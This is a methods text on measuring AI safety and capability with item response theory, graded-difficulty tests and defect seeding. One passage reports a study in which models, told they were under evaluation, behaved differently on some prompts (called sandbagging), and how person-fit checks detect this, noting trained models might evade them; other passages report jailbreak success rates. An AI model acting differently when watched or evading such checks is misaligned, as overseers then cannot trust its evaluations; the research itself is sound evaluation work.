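One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk picks the best option.

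To describe such items, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two logistic curves, one rising at a lower limit b_l and one falling at an upper limit b_u:

P = A × 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b_l))) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(b_u − θ)))

The constant A makes the curve peak at 1 halfway between the limits. The full version steepens the slopes when the range between them is narrow, so that P stays near 0.5 at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

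The researchers used system prompts to push 12 language models towards or away from four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. In most cases the estimated propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included Nemotron, whose measured introversion barely responded (0.12).

The estimates also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. For a predictor trained on five of six existing benchmarks and tested on the sixth, adding propensities to capabilities improved accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (p = 0.007). The gain was close to zero when the predictor had already seen questions from the same benchmarks.

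Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not test refusal, but it seems to fit their description. A model that refuses too little helps with harm, and one that refuses too much is useless for borderline but harmless requests. For any single request, a stronger tendency to refuse is either better or worse. The best range appears only when a test includes both harmful and harmless requests, which is another reason not to score them separately and report only one score.

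Another advantage of their method is that it sets item parameters without a pool of models. GPT-4.1 reads each item and assigns its limits according to a written guide, so the limits stay the same when researchers add models to the comparison, though they depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach with a general set of propensities, so researchers do not have to invent a new scale for each problem.

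A ceiling can occur here too. If an item accepts a wide range of propensities, every model well inside the range passes, so the responses cannot show how those models differ.

### Person-fit checks

IRT can also flag unlikely response patterns. Suppose a model at θ = 0 gets exactly one of two items right, and the items have difficulties of −2 and 2, both with a = 1. The model is about 55 times as likely to pass the easy item and fail the hard one as to do the reverse. Both patterns give the same raw score, but passing only the hard item would be suspicious.

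A person-fit statistic summarizes this comparison in one number for the whole test. The most common one, l_z, takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed responses, subtracts the value expected for a model with that θ, and divides by the standard deviation. A very negative l_z means the response pattern is improbable. According to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), its uses in human testing include detecting fraud and careless answers.

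Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried l_z on models after using a system prompt to tell each one that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers call this sandbagging, although here it raises the model's safety score instead of lowering it. The instruction applied to every prompt, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only to prompts with a trigger phrase.

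| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 90% |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Every prompt | 35% |

The researchers set the threshold to also flag 10% of the unaltered models. They based it on the models' actual results, which was sensible because l_z does not follow a standard normal distribution when θ is itself an estimate. The resulting threshold was −0.87, whereas a standard normal distribution would have put it at −1.28.

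Selective caution creates an odd pattern in which a model refuses some difficult prompts but fails on easier ones. Caution on every prompt mostly looks like the ordinary behaviour of a stricter model, so person-fit statistics usually miss it. The 35% rate also depends heavily on the wording of the system prompt. The rate was 18% to 20% with two of the three wordings and 70% with the third, which gave the model an incentive.

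To catch uniform caution, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared θ from a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This flagged 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of cases of each kind. The comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's normal behaviour. A model that has recognised every test since its release would show no shift in θ.

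Both checks are also weakest when scores are near the ceiling. A model that passes every item has no surprising failures for person-fit to detect, and a model that already scores near 100% can barely change its score by becoming more cautious. The researchers gave their models instructions instead of training them to hide anything, and they warn that a model trained to evade the checks might succeed.

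A third check compares answers item by item, including between models that test alike. Among 134 models, a 40-item test could distinguish all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs on at least one benchmark. Those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items out of roughly 5,000. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the same model can get different results on a second run. The median rate of such changes was 2.8% on a benchmark with a stable grader and 25% on TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording could alter the score. Still, models with equal traits can clearly behave differently on individual prompts.

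### Limits of the method

Studies of human test-takers often have thousands of participants, but the safety studies had between 29 and 192 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that uncertainty about item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding items rather than models improves estimates of the models' traits but generally does little for estimates of item difficulty and discrimination.

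Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the resulting instability by dividing their set of models into two halves. They picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of it. This rose to 68% when the estimates used a prior that treated extreme values as unlikely, so which items looked best was still partly due to chance.

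The effective number of models is also smaller than 192. The sample includes 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varies less within families than between them. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, recording each model's probability of passing an item, instead of a single pass or fail, gives the same precision with fewer models.

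Item parameters also depend on the models used to estimate them, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed properties of the prompts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, cautions that its estimates may not hold for larger frontier models. The newest Anthropic models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. If a later model handles a type of prompt that earlier models found difficult, the old item parameters will overstate the difficulty and make the model's trait estimate too high. Developers would have to keep re-estimating the parameters with current models, which reduces the savings.

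Both safety studies reduced each response to a pass or a fail. On the benchmarks where a language model graded the answers, Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it got the highest safety rating, so a slightly imperfect answer and a seriously harmful one both became failures. Versions of IRT for graded responses would keep that distinction. They might also extend the useful range of a test, because two models that rarely fail may still differ in how bad their failures are.

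Both studies used prompts that called for a single response. Many of the failures that later surprised developers happened during long tasks with tools or among groups of agents, and no published result yet shows whether one trait, or three, would describe behaviour in these settings. An agent's early mistake can also affect everything it does afterwards, so such tasks may break the assumption that responses are independent once θ is known, which would make the standard errors too small.

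## Building tests of graded difficulty

Testers can use item response theory to find the most informative items in a benchmark, but the items have to be written first. In a test of graded difficulty, the items run from easy to very hard along a known dimension, such as task length. Testers then learn where on that scale a model starts to fail.

### The design procedure

Designers first choose a dimension of difficulty to vary, such as how long a task takes a person. It should be relevant to the harm in question and, ideally, measurable without running a model, so that they can place each task on the scale in advance. They then write tasks at regular intervals along that dimension and keep everything else as constant as they can.

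The next step is to pilot the tasks on the baseline, the model or set-up that the experiment will compare with others. Designers need each task's pass rate, because an average can hide tasks that the baseline always passes or always fails. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

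Suppose a test has 60 such tasks, with pass rates of 99% on 20, 50% on 20 and 1% on 20, for an average of 50%. If a new condition raises the model's trait by one logit, the average rises by only 8.5 points, compared with 23 points if every task had started at 50%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 20 tasks in the middle.

Designers keep mostly tasks with middling pass rates, because each response to them gives the most information. For example, they could run each task ten times in a pilot and keep the tasks passed three to seven times. That rule keeps 89% of tasks whose true pass rate is 50%, but only about 1% of those whose true rate is 95%. A test that has to last for several generations of models also needs some tasks that today's models almost always fail.

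Some tasks will look harder in the pilot than they are. Suppose a pool has 10,000 harmful prompts, and a model fails 100 of them on 90% of tries and the rest on 1%. If designers run each prompt once and keep the failures, they should expect to keep about 189 prompts. When they run those again, the same model will pass about 57% of them. The baseline score therefore has to come from a new run, not from the pilot.

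When designers replace an old test with a harder one, they keep some of the old items, called anchors, to compare results across versions. Suppose the anchors had an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale, and researchers get −0.9 for the same anchors when they estimate difficulty for the new version from a stronger group of models. If the two scales have the same unit, adding 1.1 to every new estimate puts it on the old scale. The anchors have to be items that both generations of models sometimes fail. Designers should also drop any anchor that has become much easier relative to the others, since it may have leaked into training data.

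Testers can also link two versions of a test by running the old models on the new one. METR did this only in part when it expanded its set of tasks in January 2026. It did not re-estimate any models from before 2023, so it cannot compare growth rates between the versions over the whole period (METR, 2026).

Finally, designers decide in advance when to retire the test. They might stop using it to compare models once the baseline passes 90% of items, since detecting a one-logit gain then takes about four times as many trials as at 50%. Without a fixed rule, a developer could drop a test after an embarrassing result or keep a saturated one because the scores look good. A retired behaviour test is still worth running occasionally, because it can detect a large drop in safety in a new model.

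### Task length

METR's time horizons are the best-known scale of this kind. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A longer horizon means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model.

To measure the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times per task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve:

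log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). If β were 0.6, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
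| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that the horizon of the best models now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks during this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

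The estimates became much less certain as models approached the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and attributes its width to a nearly saturated test. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates.

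METR already had this problem in January, when it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

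The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

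Longer tasks are not always harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 METR tasks and 26 models, letting difficulty follow any rising curve instead of a straight line in log time. Difficulty hardly changed between about two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Test designers can check for this in pilot data by plotting each task's pass rate against its place on the test's difficulty scale.

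### Steps completed

Testers can also grade a long task by how far a model gets. The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, takes 32 steps to complete, so a model that never finishes can still get partial credit. As with task length, a higher score indicates a more dangerous model.

If a model passes each step with probability s, and a failed step ends the run, its chance of finishing is s³². The two ways of scoring are useful at different levels of ability:

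| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 73% | 27.2 |

Counting the steps each model completes distinguishes the weaker models from one another, even though all of them would almost certainly fail to finish. At the bottom of the table, a model that passes 95% of single steps and one that passes 99% perform similarly on short tasks but very differently on the whole sequence. A long task can therefore be a hard test even if each step is easy.

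Results for two OpenAI models fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, but Astra solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, and Sol did not. Zero Energy also had strong defences, so the length of the attack probably explains only part of the difference.

Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents can often retry, so the formula is only a rough guide. One very hard early step can also stop every model at the same place, which creates a floor effect in the step count. Testers can get around this by starting some runs just after that step. They should report those runs separately, because a model that needs help with a step could not have carried out the attack alone.

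### Effort needed to break a safeguard

Evaluators can grade a test of safeguards by how much effort an attacker needs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, so a lower figure is safer. In its November 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra's figures were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while those for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

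The two models' safeguards therefore hold against a single attempt at chemical misuse 98.6% and 94.3% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the safeguards would hold against 50 attempts in a row 49% and 5% of the time. The conversion adds no information, but it shows why testers should allow many attempts, and why two models that both refuse nearly everything can offer quite different protection against a persistent attacker.

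Attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and vary in skill. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In a November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke at least one model, averaging about 133 successes each. The average rate therefore depends heavily on who takes part, and the best attackers may quickly break a model that most participants cannot.

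Testers can measure a safeguard's strength in expert hours instead of attempts, because hours include the time an attacker spends planning. But experts who have already broken one model may break its successor faster by reusing what they learned, which would make the newer safeguards look weaker than they are. Assigning experts to models at random reduces this bias. When a team gives up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", and leaving it out or recording it as exactly 40 would understate the safeguard's strength.

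### Conversation length and ambiguity

Safety behaviour can also get worse over a long conversation. In Anthropic's suicide and self-harm tests of Mythos 5.1, where a higher rate is safer, the system prompt raised the rate by less than one point for single messages but by 34 points for long conversations.

This comparison does not show what made the conversations hard, because they were longer and the simulated user also moved gradually towards the harmful goal and kept pressing. To separate these effects, testers could put the same harmful request after one, five, 20 and 50 turns of ordinary conversation. In another set, they could fix the length and vary how plainly the user states the harmful purpose.

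Ambiguity is harder to grade than length because it can change the correct answer. Refusing is right when a user openly plans to hurt someone, but may be wrong when the same question has an innocent reading. A score below 100% on the most ambiguous items might therefore reflect disagreement about the right response rather than a fault in the model. Designers can ask several experts to judge each item before testing any model, and drop items on which the experts disagree. They can also pair each ambiguous request with a similarly worded harmless one, so that refusing everything does not earn a high score.

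OpenAI built its newer set of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This reliably leaves room for improvement, but it favours later models because the set targets their predecessors' weaknesses. A new model that fails just as often overall, but on different requests, will still look safer. Adding prompts that a third model failed, or that people wrote without reference to any model, would make the comparison fairer.

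### Rewording a saturated set

Writing hard items takes time, so testers may prefer to alter the prompts they already have. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They took 97 prompts about self-harm, violence and bias from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Both models refused more than 95% of them. The researchers then changed the prompts in seven ways and tested both models on the resulting 1,836 variants.

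Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases as ones where a model had refused the original request but complied with a variant. The researchers read them and found only 19 real failures. In the others, the change had removed the harmful intent, or the model had not complied.

The variants produced new failures in about 0.5% of the 3,672 trials, so rewording did little to make the set harder. A developer who relied on the classifiers would have put the figure at 8.5% and wrongly concluded that the new set produced more than enough failures to compare models. The true rate could be somewhat above 0.5%, because people checked only the cases that the classifiers had flagged.

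Rewording was more useful for finding counterexamples. Moshood and colleagues identified 56 safety claims in the two models' system cards, 29 of which could be tested by prompting. The SORRY-Bench prompts covered 17 of these, and for nine of them, refusal was the right behaviour to check. The 19 failures contradicted six of those nine claims. In one case, Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when the researchers changed the wording, and listed them again in four repeat runs.

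The researchers wrote their variants without seeing the models' responses. An attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the reply would probably find more failures, but then the test's difficulty would depend on the attacker and the model.

### Evidence in solved tasks

A capability test may still be informative after models solve everything in it. Two models can reach the same correct answer in different ways, perhaps one directly and the other after several mistakes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict how models will do on harder tasks.

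The researchers recreated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they took the three best models from the previous half-year and labelled a task "saturated" if all three had solved it. They then tried to predict newer models' scores on the remaining, harder tasks, using only those newer models' transcripts from saturated tasks they had solved. To compare models across periods, they held each item's difficulty fixed, much as test designers do with anchor items.

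In the best method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts, and older models of known ability were used to convert its judgements into a score. The average squared error for 16 newer models was 0.26, about a fifth of the error of the baseline, which used saturated scores alone. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, gave errors of 0.86 to 1.01, and none of these methods was significantly better than the baseline.

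The fivefold improvement probably overstates what the transcripts add. Since every model had solved all the tasks shown, the baseline predicted that each new model would match the average older one. New models are usually better, so even a method that assumed a steady rate of progress might have beaten it. The simpler methods failed, which suggests that the paired comparisons provided useful information, but a baseline that allowed for progress would have been a stronger test.

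The method also failed when models changed abruptly. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method was no better than the baseline in four of ten periods. Such underestimates would be especially serious on a dangerous-capability test, because developers would make them just when a model's abilities had jumped.

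Another obstacle is that companies often withhold their models' written reasoning from outsiders, so the main experiments relied largely on open-weight models. Without the reasoning, the error rose three- to fourfold in programming, cybersecurity and science. The researchers also did not test refusals or other safety behaviour, and a one-line refusal contains far less to compare than a long solution. For now, transcripts are more useful as an early warning that two models with the same score differ than as a replacement for harder tasks.

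### Whether harder items measure the same thing

The main objection to all these methods is that a harder item may test something else. Asking for a minor figure from an obscure appendix is an easy way to write an AI safety question that no model can answer, but the question would test memory for trivia. A very long conversation may test whether a model can keep track of the text, and a confusing prompt may test reading. Scores would spread out again, but the new differences might have nothing to do with safety.

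Nguyen and Fithian offer five useful checks for scales like METR's. The first three are whether the tasks represent the real ones, whether a single ability explains the results, and whether human time means the same thing across tasks. The last two, the only ones their own analysis covers, are whether human time predicts how hard a task is for AI and whether equal steps on the scale mean equal changes in difficulty. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, but the relationship is flat between two and 30 minutes. On tasks about understanding videos, METR found little connection between human time and AI success.

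Designers need evidence that the easy and hard items measure the same trait. A smooth rise in difficulty does not show this, because trivia questions can also run smoothly from easy to hard. Designers can test it by giving both sets of items to older or weaker models, which still fail some of the easy ones. The newest models all pass the easy items, so their scores on those items cannot be used to rank them. If the two sets rank the older or weaker models in much the same order, they probably measure the same trait. If the rankings still differ sharply after more runs, the hard items probably depend on another ability.

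Control items can test for a specific alternative. To check whether long conversations measure safety or just memory, testers could add a harmless rule, such as always using metric units, and see how well the model follows it as the conversation grows. The invented figures below show how to read the results:

| | After 1 turn | After 50 turns: losing track | After 50 turns: weaker safety judgement |
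|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless rule followed | 99% | 80% | 99% |

The refusal score falls by the same amount in both cases, but the causes differ. If the model also forgets about metric units, the developer should first improve its handling of long conversations. If it remembers them, the gradual pressure or the harmful content is a more likely cause.

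Sometimes a test should measure a model's ability to keep track of a long task. A real attack on a company takes many steps, so a model that loses track halfway is less dangerous than one that doesn't, and a test of attack capability should reflect that. Similarly, someone who gets harmful advice after 50 turns is harmed whatever caused the model to give it. Measuring this ability is a problem only when testers use the score to support a narrower claim, such as that one model has better judgement about harm than another.

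Results from real work are the strongest check, and for METR's scale they are mixed. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Faisal describes an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that models could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The scale may measure one consistent ability, but that ability appears to be much narrower than doing a software engineer's job.

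METR has responded by adding tasks that require judgement, including one in which models design evaluations for METR's own use. Faisal reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough to use, but their ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. METR has too few judgement tasks to say yet how fast models are improving at them, and longer programming tasks would not help to measure this.

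## Seeded defects in software testing

When a test finds no faults in a program, either the program is sound or the test is insensitive. Software engineers check for insensitivity by deliberately inserting faults, called seeded defects, and counting how many the test finds. A high count means that the test is sensitive to faults like the seeded ones, not that the program is reliable.

### Error seeding

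Defect seeding comes from wildlife research, in which biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and later check what share of a new catch has tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with suggesting a version for software. In Mills's 1972 method, one group adds known errors to a program and another group tests it. If the testers find a given share of the seeded errors, they have presumably found about the same share of the real ones.

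McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, gives an example with 50 seeded faults. The testers find 31 of them, along with 600 real faults. The estimate is:

total real faults = real faults found × (faults seeded / seeded faults found)

This gives 600 × 50/31, or about 968 real faults, of which 368 are still in the program.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 50 seeds. Finding one more seed would have lowered it by 30. The 95% interval for the share of seeds found runs from about 48% to 74%, so the total could be from about 810 to 1,250 by chance alone.

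The larger weakness is the assumption that seeded faults represent real ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) states this as a condition of the method. If testers find real faults only half as often as seeded ones, the 600 real faults found are 31% of the total instead of 62%. The program then had about 1,935 real faults, and about 1,335 remain. This is far outside the interval, and adding more seeds of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

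Seeding can also overestimate the number of real faults. Andrews (2005) found that faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If testers in McConnell's example were 1.25 times as likely to find a real fault as a seeded one, the program would have about 774 real faults, with 174 still undetected.

Two testers can estimate the total number of faults without seeding any by working independently and comparing their lists. If one finds 400 faults, the other finds 350 and 150 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400 × 350/150, or about 933. But faults that are hard for everyone to find bias this method too. Both testers find mostly the easy ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

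McConnell advises spreading the seeded defects across all of a program's functions and all levels of severity. This helps, but a severe defect can still be easy to find, such as one that crashes the program at startup.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each. Software creates these mutants by following simple rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement. The developer then runs the program's tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught that mutant. The mutation score is:

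score = K / (M − E)

Here M is the number of mutants, K is the number the tests catch, and E is the number that behave exactly like the original program. No test can catch these "equivalent" mutants. A higher score means a more sensitive set of tests.

*Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. It returns a if a < b, and otherwise returns b. The first three mutants below come from the lecture, and the fourth is a further possibility:

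| Version | Result for a = 2, b = 1 | Result for a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| "<" replaced by ">" | 2 (caught) | 2 (caught) |
| Always returns b | 1 (missed) | 2 (caught) |
| "<" replaced by "≤" | 1 (equivalent) | 1 (equivalent) |
| Always returns a | 2 (caught) | 1 (missed) |

Suppose a developer has made only the first three mutants and written only the test in the middle column. The test catches one of the two mutants that can be caught, for a score of 50%. The surviving mutant always returns b, so the developer learns that the missing test is one that puts the smaller number first, like the test in the last column.

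That second test alone scores 100% on the same three mutants, yet it would miss the fourth, a function that always returns its first number. The score reached its ceiling because the mutants were too easy or too few, even though the tests still had an obvious gap.

Equivalent mutants make the score harder to interpret because no general procedure can identify all of them. If tests catch 152 of 200 mutants, the score is 76% if no mutants are equivalent, 80% if 10 are and 95% if 40 are. The score also depends on whether developers count mutants in code that the tests never run. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), excluding these mutants raised one score from 26.09% to 41.38%.

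Google largely avoids these problems by not using the mutation score. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company shows surviving mutants to developers during code review. Google creates at most one mutant per line and shows no more than seven per file. Developers can add a test for each one or mark it as not useful.

The researchers studied almost 15 million of these mutants. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they changed or added (rank correlation 0.9). In projects that reported only which lines the tests ran, the correlation was slightly negative. The tests also caught more of the mutants that Google generated for later changes, so developers were not just writing tests for the mutants they had seen. The projects chose whether to join, so other differences between them may explain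 part of the result.

### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

A mutant is a useful substitute for a real fault if the tests that catch it also tend to catch real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs, using 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it, and checked whether that test also caught a mutant the other tests had missed.

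It did for 73% of the faults. Of the remaining 95, 32 would have needed better or additional rules for making mutants, such as swapping two arguments of the same type. No obvious rule could have imitated the other 63.

The link was weak for individual faults. When the added test ran no new code, it caught two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests caught no additional mutants. There were about 640 mutants for each fault, so catching two more would raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points. A set of tests can therefore start to catch a real fault with almost no change in its mutation score.

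Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they are larger. When they compared sets of the same size in C and Java programs, mutation score correlated only weakly with real faults found. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Even so, the sets with the highest scores found significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size.

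These results support using mutants to improve tests more than using mutation scores to rank them. Later work also suggests that the choice of mutants matters a lot. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. The study measured coupling on its own scale, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier 73%.

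Language models may produce better mutants than fixed rules, which can overrepresent simple arithmetic and logical mistakes, according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a model examples of real bugs from similar code and trained it on mutants that matched real bugs. They tested the method on 1,991 other bugs in Java programs. Its real-bug detection rate, which measures whether tests that expose real bugs also catch the mutants, was 93%, compared with 58% and 32% for two earlier methods that also used language models.

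The mutants were still imperfect copies of real bugs, with an average score of 0.38 on a scale where 1 means that exactly the same tests fail for both. There is less evidence for neural networks. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no earlier work had systematically checked whether mutants represent real faults in these networks.

### When a test catches every seed

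If the testers in McConnell's example had found all 50 seeds, the formula would have estimated that no real faults remained. Even if the seeds were perfectly representative, the testers could have missed up to 5.8% of the real faults, by the calculation behind the rule of three, which would leave up to 37 in the program. If the seeds were so much easier to find that the testers caught only half of the real faults, 600 would remain.

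*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes this ceiling in a study of AI code review. Several AI models made claims about faults in code, and another model scored each claim as true or false. The scorer judged none of the 178 claims from one version of the system to be false. The reviewers may have been very accurate, or the scorer may have been too lenient.

Kwon mixed fabricated claims into the scorer's input at three intended levels of difficulty. The scorer rejected all 206, so the levels made no difference. Many of the fabrications mentioned things that did not exist in the code, which the scorer could detect without reading closely. Kwon concluded that seeded errors can calibrate a scorer only for errors that are no harder to detect than the seeded ones.

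Kwon then made 12 harder seeds by taking claims that the scorer had accepted and changing one detail in each, such as a location or a number. The prediction recorded in advance was that the scorer would reject 40% to 75% of them, but it rejected all 12. It accepted 11 of 12 unaltered claims and gave no verdict on the other, so it was not rejecting everything.

This makes a lenient scorer less likely, but the evidence is limited. Six of the altered claims said the code was correct, and the scorer could have rejected those on form alone. It missed none of the other six, but it could still accept up to 39% of such claims. Kwon also never found a difficulty at which the scorer began to fail, so the harder seeds reached a ceiling too.

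Seeds can also be easy to detect because something gives them away. Kwon discarded a first version of the harder test because the labels revealed which claims were false. The original fabrications had labels containing the word "SEED", but the scorer still rejected all 12 when the labels were neutral.

A set of checks can have perfect results because nobody has tried a fault that it would miss. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) built an evaluation for AI agents that help banks check their credit models. Three earlier versions passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively), yet together they contained nine defects. In one, the comparison program never ran the software it was supposed to compare, so every comparison passed. In another, missing answers did not count as failures.

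Ahmadi Achachlouei found these defects in AI-assisted reviews after the automated checks had missed them, and then recreated them as 16 mutants. The current checks reject all 16, but three survived until the author added checks aimed at them, so the perfect score shows only that these particular mistakes are unlikely to return. Three reworded hints that give away an answer still pass all 64 current checks.

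Seeds of graded difficulty make this kind of ceiling visible. They can also improve the estimate of how many faults remain, as in two of the three models in the 1977 Air Force report. Suppose McConnell's 50 seeds were half easy and half hard, and testers could sort the real faults in the same way:

| | Seeds found | Real faults found | Estimated real faults | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
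| Easy | 24 of 25 | 400 | 417 | 17 |
| Hard | 7 of 25 | 200 | 714 | 514 |
| Both, estimated separately | 31 of 50 | 600 | 1,131 | 531 |
| Both, estimated together | 31 of 50 | 600 | 968 | 368 |

These invented figures have the same totals as the original example, but the estimate of remaining faults is 44% higher, and nearly all of those faults are hard to find. The hard group's estimate depends on only seven seeds, so testers would need more hard seeds. They would also need to judge each seed's difficulty by something other than whether the test found it.

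### Repeated runs on the same seeds

Kwon's main experiment compared ways of finding eight defects planted in code, one per file. Each version of the system reviewed every file three times, making 24 runs per version. A version with one pass found the defect in 14 runs. Two versions with a second pass found it in 18 and 22, and an outside tool found it in nine.

| Comparison | Runs that found the defect | p, treating 24 runs as independent | p, treating eight files as independent |
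|---|---|---|---|
| Better two-pass version and one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Other two-pass version and outside tool | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |

Both differences looked significant until Kwon accounted for the correlation between runs on the same file. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the reviewers found the defect either every time or never. Three runs on one file therefore provided little more information than a single run.

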